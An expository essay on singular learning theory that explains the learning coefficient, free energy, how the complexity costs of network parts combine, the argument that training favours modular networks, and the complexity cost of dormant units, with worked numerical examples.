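# The complexity cost of unused and redundant machinery in neural networks

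## What do degeneracy and the learning coefficient measure?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. Training doesn't guarantee that every part of the finished network is useful. The network may contain a circuit (a group of weights that together carry out a computation) that has no effect on the output for any training input. It may also contain two circuits that do the same job, or more units than its task needs.

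Singular learning theory offers a way to measure how much such machinery adds to a network's complexity. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, began developing this mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in the late 1990s, and other researchers have since applied it to neural networks. The theory measures complexity with a single number, the learning coefficient.

It is hard to guess in advance how much unused machinery adds to a network's complexity, because two reasonable ideas of simplicity seem to conflict. An extra circuit seems to make a network more complex if simplicity means having a short description, since there is more to describe. But it may add no complexity if a simple solution is one that many parameter settings produce, since parameters that do nothing can take any value. Troiani and Murfet (2026) study both ideas in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Their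 example of the first is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and their example of the second is the learning coefficient.

A rule's volume in program space is closely related to the length of its shortest description. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long and a certain rule needs only 60 of those bits. The other 40 can be anything, so 2^40 programs implement the rule, and a program drawn at random implements it with probability 2^(−60). A prior that favors short descriptions would give the rule the same weight. In this sense, according to *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, simpler hypotheses take up exponentially more volume in program space. But some of those 2^40 programs use the 40 free bits for an elaborate routine that never runs. These programs look complicated when written out in full, but they still count toward the simple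 rule's volume.

### Loss, prior and posterior

For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. L(w) is the average of this loss over n training examples, where w stands for all the parameters. Logarithms here are natural, so the loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive. It multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gave to the data, e^(−nL(w)), then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. An excess loss of δ above the minimum multiplies a setting's probability by e^(−nδ) relative to the best settings. With a million examples, an excess loss of one hundred-thousandth reduces that probability by a factor of about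 22,000, while an excess of one ten-millionth reduces it by only about 10%. So after n examples the posterior is mostly on settings within roughly 1/n of the minimum loss, and the probability of a type of solution depends on how many such settings it has.

### The volume of low-loss parameters

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, the loss tolerance. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the speed of the shrinking is what matters. In the simplest cases

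V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

for small ε, with c a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes it as a generalized dimension of the set of optimal parameters, equal to the limit of log V(ε) / log ε as ε goes to zero.

Levine (2026) gives two examples of the learning coefficient λ in *Math for AI safety*. With one parameter and excess loss w², the settings within tolerance form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With two parameters and excess loss a²b², the loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the optimal set is a pair of crossing lines. The area within tolerance is of order √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2, but there is now a logarithmic factor. In general, V(ε) includes a factor of (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is called the multiplicity. In the second example, m = 2.

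A large network has many solutions, and λ for the whole parameter space does not distinguish between them. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) therefore restricts the volume to a small ball around one solution and calls the exponent in that ball the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving an already small tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so the paper interprets λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the solution twice as accurately.

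A low λ goes with degeneracy, the property that many parameter settings near a solution give the same, or nearly the same, loss.

### Free energy

The probability that the model gives to the data before learning, averaged over the prior, is its Bayesian evidence. Minus the logarithm of the evidence is the free energy, F. One can compute it separately for each region of parameter space by averaging over that region only, and the region with the lowest free energy then holds the most posterior probability. For a region around a solution with loss L and local learning coefficient λ, the leading terms are

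F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The second term follows from the volume law. After n examples, the settings that still fit well are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. They occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the same total exactly into n times the average training loss under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. On that reading, the complexity term measures how much the data have narrowed the learner's initial guess.

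Between two regions with equal loss, the ratio of posterior probabilities is therefore about n raised to the difference in λ, so the more degenerate region is favored, and increasingly so as n grows. When the losses differ, the linear term nL eventually outweighs the logarithm, so a Bayesian learner will prefer a more complex solution with lower loss once it has seen enough examples. Low λ also goes with good prediction. Levine explains that the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on fresh data from the same source exceeds the best possible error by about λ/n.

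The formula is an approximation for large n, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the conditions under which it holds. It omits a term −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. When λ is in the thousands, these are small compared with λ log n, but not compared with the complexity cost of a single parameter, since log log n is 2.6 nats at a million examples.

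All of this describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting at once. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space and may not end up where the posterior concentrates.

### What a free parameter saves

In an ordinary, or regular, statistical model, every change of the parameters changes the predictions, and the loss is quadratic near its minimum. With d parameters, the low-loss set is an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The free energy becomes nL + (d/2) log n, which is the Bayesian information criterion, used to penalize models for their parameters.

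Neural networks are not regular. If all the weights leaving a unit are zero, changing the weights entering it does not affect the network's output. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones gives the same function. Each of these is a free direction, a way of changing the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged.

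Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, work out what a free direction does in the simplest case. Suppose that, in suitable coordinates, the excess loss near a solution is a sum of d′ squares, c₁w₁² + … + c_d′ w_d′², and that the remaining parameters do not appear in it at all. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d′/2) divided by the square root of the product of the c's. The free parameters contribute a constant factor, so λ = d′/2. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, Murfet gives the example of ten variables and a loss with eight squares: λ is 8/2, where a regular model would have 10/2. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the rule as

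λ = (N − N_free) / 2,

with N the number of parameters and N_free the number of free directions.

Each pinned parameter lowers the log posterior odds of a solution by ½ log n. At n = 1,000,000 that is about 6.9 nats, or ten bits, which lowers the odds by a factor of a thousand. A parameter that is free to vary doesn't lower them. The steepness of the loss matters much less, because the c's enter only through the constant. Making one direction a hundred times more curved lowers the log odds by 2.3 nats, whatever the value of n.

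With enough data, even a small reduction in loss outweighs the complexity penalty for extra machinery. Suppose one solution has ten more pinned parameters than another and a loss lower by 0.0001 nats per example. On n examples, the extra parameters add a penalty of 5 log n nats and reduce the total loss by 0.0001n nats. At 100,000 examples the penalty is 58 nats and the reduction is 10, so the simpler solution dominates. The two balance near 670,000 examples, and at a million the reduction is 100 nats against a penalty of 69. The hard case is circuits that don't improve the loss at all.

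The same count also has a meaning in terms of description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender and a receiver who both know a network's architecture. The sender transmits rounded parameters, then the data in a code based on the resulting network. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, to leading order. The best rounding has a tolerance of order 1/n, because n examples cannot support finer distinctions. A regular model with d parameters takes about (d/2) log(1/ε) to specify to within ε, and one free parameter reduces this to ((d−1)/2) log(1/ε), because the sender doesn't need to send digits for a parameter whose value makes no difference.

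So the learning coefficient is a kind of description length relative to a given architecture. A reply to *My criticism of singular learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses functions that look simple as computer programs but have a high λ. It argues that the coefficient measures how complex a distribution is to represent with that model's parameters, not how complex the distribution is in isolation. Troiani and Murfet connect this relative measure to an absolute one, the code length of a dataset under the Solomonoff distribution. They prove that this length is at most nL + λ log n plus smaller terms, which include a constant, independent of n, for describing the model. This is only an upper bound, so a much shorter program that looks nothing like a neural network might also produce the data.

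### Why flat directions are not enough

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. When the loss is locally a sum of squares, the directions of zero curvature are the free ones, and λ is half the Hessian's rank. In other cases, using the Hessian to count free directions or calculate λ can give badly wrong results.

A single parameter with excess loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, so it is free by the Hessian count. But the settings within a tolerance ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of one in a million, a parameter with loss w² must stay within 0.001 of its best value and one with loss w⁴ within about 0.03, while a free parameter can take any value. The quartic parameter adds a quarter of log n to the complexity, or 3.5 nats at a million examples, which is half as much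 as an ordinary parameter adds.

Counting free parameters with the Hessian fails in a different way for a²b², which is zero along two crossing lines. At the crossing point, one can move a or b but not both while keeping the function at zero, and λ is 1/2. The Hessian is zero in every direction there, which wrongly suggests two free parameters. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, the rank of the Hessian gives only a lower bound on the learning coefficient. Murfet and colleagues apply a broader criticism of the Hessian to the usual arguments for the old idea that "flat" minima generalize well. Those arguments approximate the posterior by a bell curve whose width comes from the Hessian, and this approximation is invalid for neural networks because the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every optimal setting.

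### Finite tolerance and behavioural loss

The definition of λ takes the limit of zero tolerance, which corresponds to infinite data. Real training sets are finite, and a trained network is at best close to some clean algorithm, with noise on top. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore drop the limit and define a learning coefficient at each tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε,

which is the local slope of log V against log ε.

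Their example is a single parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. As the tolerance ε shrinks, λ(ε) rises from close to 1/4, where the quartic term dominates, to 1/2, where the quadratic term does. The change happens around ε = c⁴. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 10⁻², 0.36 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.495 at 10⁻⁶. The parameter would, in effect, be quartic for a learner with a hundred examples and an ordinary quadratic one for a learner with a million.

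If w is equally likely to start anywhere between −1 and 1, specifying it precisely enough to meet a tolerance of one in a million takes 4.6 nats. That is more than the 3.5 for a pure quartic and less than the 6.9 that λ = 1/2 would suggest. For parameters that matter only slightly, the limiting value of λ can therefore be a poor guide to their complexity at a realistic amount of data.

A second change concerns the loss itself. Two networks can have the same average loss and make different mistakes, and the volume V(ε) counts them as equivalent. Besides, networks in practical use have rarely reached a true minimum, and without a minimum the LLC is not well defined. For both reasons Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which measures how far the outputs of a changed network move from those of the original:

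L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Here θ* is the original parameter setting, θ is the changed one, f is the function each computes, and the sum runs over the n inputs x in the training set. This loss only defines a landscape in which the original network is always at a minimum, with a value of zero, and is not used for training. Matching the original network output by output is stricter than matching its average loss, so the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss is at least as high as that of the training loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses a similar method, with the divergence between output probabilities in place of squared distance.

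The effective parameter count, N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), is twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at tolerance ε. A network with 1,000 parameters, of which 300 are free and the rest ordinary, has an effective parameter count of 700. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing ε to suit the question, for instance by setting it to the amount by which networks trained from different random starting points differ from one another. The choice of inputs also matters, because two networks that agree on the whole training set have a behavioural loss of zero between them, however differently they behave on other inputs.

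## When do the costs of separate parts add up, and does that favour modular networks?

The complexity term λ log n applies to a whole solution, so finding one circuit's contribution requires knowing how the network's learning coefficient depends on the coefficients of its parts. In the simplest case, the parts' coefficients add. Bushnaq and colleagues build on that case to argue that networks made of separate modules should tend to have lower learning coefficients than networks with entangled parts, and that learning should therefore favor modular networks. The addition rule is a theorem, but the step from it to their conclusion about modular networks is much less secure.

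### The rule for sums

Write K(w) for the excess loss at w. Suppose the parameters fall into two groups, w₁ and w₂, that the prior draws the two groups independently, and that

K(w) = K₁(w₁) + K₂(w₂).

Then λ = λ₁ + λ₂. Watanabe lists this among the basic properties of the learning coefficient. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (Sato and Watanabe, 2019) credits it to Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

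Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives a short proof. Let Z(n) be the average of e^(−nK(w)) over the prior. Apart from the fit term nL, minus the logarithm of Z(n) is the free energy. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral factors:

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK₁(w₁)) φ₁(w₁) dw₁ × ∫ e^(−nK₂(w₂)) φ₂(w₂) dw₂ = Z₁(n) · Z₂(n),

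where φ₁ and φ₂ are the priors on the two groups. For large n, each log Zᵢ(n) equals −λᵢ log n + (mᵢ − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder, with mᵢ the multiplicity. Adding the two logarithms gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. (Lin's own figures are twice as large, because Lin defines the coefficient for a set of functions and not for the sum of their squares.)

The volume of low-loss parameters gives the same result. If each part's loss is within ε/2, the total loss is within ε, and if the total loss is within ε, each part's loss is too. The volume V(ε) therefore lies between V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε) · V₂(ε). Halving ε changes a volume of the form c · ε^λ only by a constant factor, so both bounds have the exponent λ₁ + λ₂, and so does V(ε).

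The factorization of Z(n) holds at every n, not only in the limit, so the complexity costs of the two parts add exactly whenever the loss on the given dataset splits exactly. Squared error splits this way for a network with two sets of outputs if no parameter affects both sets, because the error is a sum over outputs and each term depends on only one group of parameters. The logarithmic loss splits in the same way when the network predicts two things independently, because the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum of logarithms.

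### The rule for products

Suppose the excess loss is a product, K₁(w₁) · K₂(w₂). It is zero whenever either factor is zero, and λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂.

The proof uses the integral of K(w)^z over the prior, as a function of z. For a single parameter between −1 and 1 with K = w², the integral is proportional to 1/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. For K = w⁴, it is proportional to 1/(4z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/4. In general, the first such point below zero is −λ. When K is a product, the integral is the product of the two separate integrals, so it becomes infinite where either of them does, and the smaller coefficient gives the first such point. Lin shows that if the two coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add, which is why the crossing lines of a²b² have λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

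Products arise when one weight multiplies the entire output of a group of other parameters. An example is the excess loss a² · (b₁² + … + b₁₀²). The ten b's alone would have λ = 5 and a alone would have λ = 1/2. The product has λ = 1/2, because setting a to zero removes the excess loss whatever values the b's take. If the loss were the sum a² + b₁² + … + b₁₀², λ would be 11/2. At a million examples, the complexity cost is about 7 nats for the product and 76 nats for the sum.

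### Two parts with one output

Most circuits in a network add their contributions to a shared output, so the loss doesn't necessarily split into a separate term for each circuit, even if the circuits share no parameters.

Let u(x) be the change in the output on input x that comes from moving the first part's parameters away from the solution, and v(x) the change that comes from moving the second part's. With squared error, and angle brackets for the average over inputs, the excess loss is

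⟨(u + v)²⟩ = ⟨u²⟩ + ⟨v²⟩ + 2⟨uv⟩.

The last term, the cross term, depends on both groups of parameters. Watanabe and Lin both give a property that helps show when it matters: two losses have the same λ if one always lies between two positive constant multiples of the other. This is because multiplying a loss by a constant rescales the tolerance without changing the exponent. Suppose that near the solution the correlation between u and v never exceeds some constant ρ < 1 in absolute value. The absolute value of the cross term is then at most ρ times ⟨u²⟩ + ⟨v²⟩, so the whole loss lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times that sum, and the costs add as before.

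When the effects are proportional to the parameter changes, this condition amounts to linear independence, meaning that the two parts cannot make any of the same changes to the output. Suppose two parts each have ten parameters and can each move the output in ten independent directions, but together they span only seventeen directions because three overlap. Then λ is 17/2 rather than 20/2. In each shared direction, the second part can undo what the first part does. This creates a free direction, a combined parameter change that leaves the output the same, which neither part has alone. The overlap is complete when the two parts are exact copies of a circuit.

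Partial overlap between parts doesn't change λ, but it lowers the cost at realistic amounts of data. If each of two parts has one parameter, and their effects are equal in size with correlation ρ, the region within tolerance is an ellipse whose area is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times the area without correlation. For ρ = 0.9999 this factor is about 71, which lowers the cost by ln 71 ≈ 4.3 nats. At a million examples, two uncorrelated parameters would cost about 14 nats together, so the overlap removes almost a third of the cost, even though λ = 1 in both cases.

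Linear independence is sufficient for costs to add, but not necessary. Suppose two parts change the output by w₁² and w₂² times the same function of the input. Their effects are perfectly correlated but always have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The loss is (w₁² + w₂²)², and λ = 1/2, the sum of the separate coefficients of 1/4. If instead the first part changes the output by w₁² times that function and the second by w₂ times it, the loss is (w₁² + w₂)². The separate coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2, but λ for the whole is 1/2 rather than their sum, 3/4, because setting w₂ = −w₁² cancels the error for any w₁.

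Cancellations along curves like this one are easy to miss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact λ of any polynomial loss in two parameters by searching for changes of variables that straighten such curves. The paper applies it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and finds that adding layers can lower λ, making the model less complex in this sense. The sum rule doesn't apply to these networks because their layers share parameters.

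The Poisson mixture, a statistical model much older than deep learning, shows how far the complexity of a whole model can be from the sum of its parts. It describes counts, for example of M kinds of event, as coming from one of several hidden sources, each with its own M average rates. Sato and Watanabe prove that λ = (Mr + H − 1)/2 when the data come from r sources, the model has H, and M is greater than 1. With ten kinds of event, a source needed to describe the data adds 11/2 to λ, half a unit for each of its ten rates and its one mixing weight. An extra source has the same eleven parameters but adds only 1/2. All the sources contribute to a single predicted distribution, so how much one adds to λ depends on what the others already do.

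The loss also splits exactly when two parts share an output but never affect it on the same input, because u(x)v(x) is then zero for every x and the cross term vanishes. This matters for circuits that handle different kinds of input. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) present more recent methods that look for this kind of separation. Both methods search for parameter directions that make no difference on a subset of the data, whereas the learning coefficient counts only directions that make no difference on the whole dataset.

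### Free directions that interact

The argument for modularity depends on the distinction between free directions that interact and those that do not. Bushnaq and colleagues introduce it with two small loss functions. The first is w₁² in a space of three parameters. As long as w₁ = 0, the loss stays at zero however w₂ and w₃ change, separately or together. These two free directions span a plane, so the effective parameter count is 3 − 2 = 1.

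The second is the crossing-lines loss again, w₁²w₂², in a space of two parameters. When either parameter moves away from zero, the other must stay near zero to keep the loss low. The effective parameter count is therefore 1 rather than 0, and the two apparently free directions count as only one. The count can also fall between 0 and 1. For w₁⁴w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and the effective count is 1/2, so the same two directions count as one and a half.

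At finite tolerance, the interacting pair adds somewhat less complexity than you would expect from its λ. If w₁ and w₂ are drawn uniformly and independently between −1 and 1, the probability that w₁²w₂² is below 10⁻⁶ is 0.0079, which corresponds to 4.8 nats. Two independently free parameters would add nothing, one ordinary parameter would add 6.9 nats, and two would add about 14. For a given set of free directions, the effective parameter count is lowest when none of them interact.

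### From separate modules to connected ones

Bushnaq and colleagues start with a network that consists of two modules, M₁ and M₂, running side by side. Each has its own inputs and its own outputs. The parameters fall into three groups: θ₁ inside the first module, θ₂ inside the second, and θ₁↔₂, the weights that could carry information from one to the other. The behavioural loss, which measures how far the outputs move from those of the original network, is then

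L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + L₁↔₂(θ₁, θ₂, θ₁↔₂).

If all the connecting weights are zero, the third term is zero and the sum rule applies. A free direction in M₁ cannot interfere with one in M₂, so the numbers of free directions add. If each module has 100 parameters, with 30 free directions in the first and 20 in the second, the effective parameter count is 70 + 80 = 150.

Next, they let M₂ depend on m of the activations inside M₁, the mediating variables v₁, …, v_m. Some changes to θ₁ that used to be free now change a mediating variable and through it the output of M₂. Only the changes that leave every mediating variable alone are sure to remain free whatever happens in M₂. To count them, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for the first module:

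L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))².

Here θ₁* is the original setting, and the sums run over the mediating variables and the inputs. The added term penalises any change to a mediating variable on any input. It is never negative, so it cannot lower λ. A single mediating variable may remove many free directions, since it has to keep its value on every input in the dataset. The paper gives the effective parameter count of the pair, with the connecting weights held at their original values, as twice the sum of the coefficients of L₁,C and L₂. If each module influences the other, the second module needs a constrained loss as well.

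Bushnaq and colleagues present this as an exact count, but comparing the losses gives only an upper limit. If M₂ responds smoothly to the mediating variables, small changes in v and in θ₂ together cause at most a proportionally small error, so the true λ cannot exceed the sum. It can be lower, because M₂ may be able to compensate for a change in v. Suppose M₁ computes v = a·x, M₂ computes b·v, and the original network has a = b = 1. The constrained loss fixes a, the second loss fixes b, and the two coefficients sum to 1. But the output depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged, and λ is 1/2. A connection between modules removes some free directions but can create others, which the formula leaves out. This weakens the argument somewhat, since the formula can overstate the complexity of connected modules.

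### The strength of a connection

Real connections usually vary in strength, so the last step takes this into account. Suppose vᵢ reaches M₂ through a single weight w. A change in vᵢ then shifts the output in proportion to w and raises the loss in proportion to w². For a loss tolerance of ε, vᵢ has to stay within about √ε/w of its original value. If w is √ε or less, vᵢ can change by a full unit without raising the loss beyond the tolerance, so the connection can be treated as absent.

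Let γ̃ be the number of free directions that a connection of strength 1 removes. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that this number is about the same for every mediating variable and that the constraints are independent. For w between √ε and 1 they obtain

γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) · γ̃.

At a tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 has the full cost, one of strength 0.1 has half, and one of strength 0.01 costs nothing. At a stricter tolerance, weak connections count for more:

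| Strength w | Allowed change in v at ε = 0.0001 | Share of full cost at ε = 0.0001 | Share of full cost at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

These shares describe the total volume that a connection removes, not the slope λ(ε) for a fixed weight. Suppose v depends on one parameter and can start anywhere between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 confines v to a tenth of that range, which costs 2.3 nats. A connection of strength 1 confines it to a hundredth, which costs 4.6 nats, so the weaker connection has half the cost, as in the table. But for any fixed strength w above √ε, the allowed range is proportional to √ε, so the slope is 1/2 and the effective parameter count, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it, is already one. They get a graded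 answer because they let w shrink along with ε. The formula is best read as a cost in nats at a given tolerance.

By this measure, several weak connections can have the same complexity cost as one strong connection, because each connection's cost is proportional to log(w/√ε), where w is its strength, and the costs of independent connections add. At ε = 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.1 have the same total cost as one of strength 1. Ten connections of strength 0.02 have about 1.5 times the cost of one of strength 1, though their strengths sum to only 0.2. A network in which two parts are connected by a few strong channels would therefore have a lower complexity cost than one in which they are connected by many weak ones.

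The costs are small compared with how much a useful connection can lower the loss. With γ̃ = 1, a million examples and a tolerance of one in a million, a connection at full strength costs 6.9 nats in total, which a reduction in loss of 0.0000069 nats per example would offset. The argument can therefore favor separating parts only when connecting them would barely lower the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest finding a trained network's modules by dividing the network in the way that minimises the sum of these logarithms across the divisions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They chose new coordinates for the activations in each layer, measured how strongly each coordinate affected those in the next layer, took the logarithm of each strength relative to the weakest connection needed for the network's accuracy, and ran a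 standard clustering algorithm on the result. The method helped pick out circuits in an image classifier and in a small transformer trained to add numbers with a fixed modulus. On two small language models, one of them GPT-2 small, interactions stayed fairly dense and the new coordinates were no easier to interpret than those of a standard method. This failure may be due to the choice of coordinates rather than the logarithmic score. The experiment tests only whether the score finds modules, so it doesn't show whether networks with clearer modules have a lower λ.

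### Is a modular network cheaper?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modularity goes with a lower effective parameter count if all else is equal. They say the argument could fail if modularity raises the count for some other reason, or if real networks have no modular solutions with low loss. They also note that the calculation holds the connecting weights fixed and leaves out what those weights add. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage of their own.

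Adding up the complexity of separate modules omits the weights between them, which can be most of the weights in a layer. A layer that joins 32 units to 32 units has 1,024 weights. If the units form four separate modules of eight, 256 of the weights lie within modules and 768 lie between them. Those 768 weights have to be zero, or close to it, for the modules to stay separate. When complexity is measured by volume, a weight that has to stay near zero is as constrained as one that has to stay near 0.7, and it adds the same ½ log n unless some other weight can compensate for it. In a description that writes out every weight, by contrast, a zero might take few bits.

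A small linear network shows that this can cancel the whole advantage. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with a matrix A of weights into the hidden units and a matrix B of weights out of them. It must copy each input to its own output, so BA must be the identity matrix I. In the modular solution, A and B are both diagonal. If the four weights connecting the modules are held at zero, each module has two weights whose product must be 1, so each has λ = 1/2 and together they have λ = 1. If all eight weights are free to move, BA = I imposes four independent constraints, so λ = 2. But λ is also 2 at every other solution, where A can be any invertible matrix, however thoroughly it mixes the two inputs, and B is its inverse.

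When modular and non-modular solutions have equal λ, which kind is favoured depends on how many of each there are, and modular ones are rare. If the entries of A were spread evenly between −1 and 1, both off-diagonal entries would lie within 0.01 of zero in about one case in 10,000. However, the equality of λ depends on the network being linear. With ReLU units, the next layer generally can't undo an arbitrary mixture so easily, so a modular solution might have a lower or higher λ than a non-modular one.

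Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether training finds modular solutions when the task itself is modular. They trained a network to take four numbers and return four outputs, each a different random nonlinear function of one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 ReLU-like units. A modular solution would have contained four separate channels, but ordinary training did not produce them. The early layers mixed the inputs and the later layers separated them again. The paper describes modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of the space of all solutions.

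Adding random noise of a constant size to the units during training didn't produce separate channels either. For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues show that such noise has the same effect as a penalty on the squared weights, which is equivalent to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Rotating the hidden units into mixtures of one another doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the penalty doesn't favour separate channels. Separate channels did appear when the noise was stronger in more active units. More noise made the channels clearer but also raised the error on test data. In a linear network trained to copy its inputs, even activity-dependent noise left the connections dense.

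This is evidence against the prediction that training drifts toward modular solutions by itself, at least for small networks of this kind. Qian and colleagues did not measure the learning coefficient λ, so their result doesn't show which step of the argument fails. The mixed solutions may have a λ as low as that of the modular ones, or the modular ones may have a lower λ and gradient descent may fail to find them. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

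Even a Bayesian learner may not favour the network with the lower λ at realistic amounts of data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum essay, notes that mathematically guaranteeing the theory's predictions requires, in the worst case, a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters, though far fewer are enough in practice for many complex systems. This matters for modularity because the argument concerns differences of a few effective parameters, and the terms that the large-n formula omits can be as large as those differences.

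A direct test would compare the learning coefficients of modular and mixed networks that solve the same task equally well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives exact local coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic units, covering solutions whose hidden features barely move during training and solutions that learn new features. Similar derivations would be needed for modular and mixed solutions. Li's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks* proposes measuring the coefficients of individual neurons and attention heads throughout a transformer's training to check whether they form clusters that match functional modules, but it reports no results.

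## What does a circuit that never affects the output cost?

A dormant circuit is a part of a network that would compute something on some inputs but doesn't affect the output on any training input. Most of its weights can usually vary freely, so they add nothing to the learning coefficient λ. But something has to keep the circuit dormant, such as a weight that must stay at zero, and this constraint can add complexity. For a single unit, the added complexity ranges from zero to hundreds of nats.

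### What keeps a unit silent

Take one hidden unit with 100 incoming weights, b, and 10 outgoing weights, a. On an input x it computes σ(b·x), where σ is its activation function, and adds a_k · σ(b·x) to the k-th output. Suppose that the training inputs vary in all 100 directions and that no other unit can compensate for changes to this one. Suppose also that n is 1,000,000, so each pinned weight adds 6.9 nats to the complexity.

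If the outgoing weights are all zero and the incoming ones are not, the unit computes something that never reaches the output. Changing the incoming weights then has no effect, so they are free. Changing the outgoing weights raises the loss by |a|² times the average of σ(b·x)², which constrains all ten of them. The unit therefore adds 10/2 = 5 to λ and about 69 nats to the complexity. A weight can be zero without being free. *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) makes a similar point about ReLU networks. A zero outgoing weight frees the weights and bias that lead into the unit, but no weight becomes free just by being small.

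A unit whose activation function is smooth and zero at zero, such as tanh, also has no effect on the output if all its incoming weights are zero. For small b, it outputs roughly b·x, so the excess loss is |a|² times the average of (b·x)². The 100 incoming weights are pinned and the 10 outgoing ones are free, so the unit adds 50 to λ, or about 691 nats of complexity. The network computes the same function on the training data as it does with zero outgoing weights, but the posterior odds favor zero outgoing weights by 10^270 to 1. With 10 inputs and 100 outputs, they would favor zero incoming weights instead.

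When both groups of weights are zero, the loss nearby is proportional to |a|² · |b|², and the product rule gives the smaller of the two coefficients, which is 5. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) calls this collapse of both groups "node-death" and describes it as the standard singularity that singular learning theory studies in two-layer networks.

A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its total input is negative, so it can be off on every input even if none of its weights is zero. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, incoming weights no larger than 0.03 in size, and a bias of −4. The weighted inputs sum to at most 3, so the total never rises above −1. You could change every incoming weight by up to 0.005 and raise the bias by up to 0.4 at the same time, and the unit would still be off on every input. The outgoing weights can take any value. The excess loss is therefore zero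 throughout a box around the solution, and the box stays the same size however small the loss tolerance becomes, so the unit adds nothing to λ. *Fisher Simplicity* proves that if a ReLU unit is off on all the data, small changes to any of its parameters don't affect the predictions.

| What keeps the unit silent | Pinned weights | Added to λ | Cost at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights are zero | 10 | 5 | 69 nats |
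| Incoming weights are zero (smooth unit) | 100 | 50 | 691 nats |
| ReLU unit is off by a margin on all training data | 0 | 0 | 0 nats |

Dormant units can be common. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) found that about 60% of ReLU units in reinforcement learning networks became dormant during training, which in effect pruned them.

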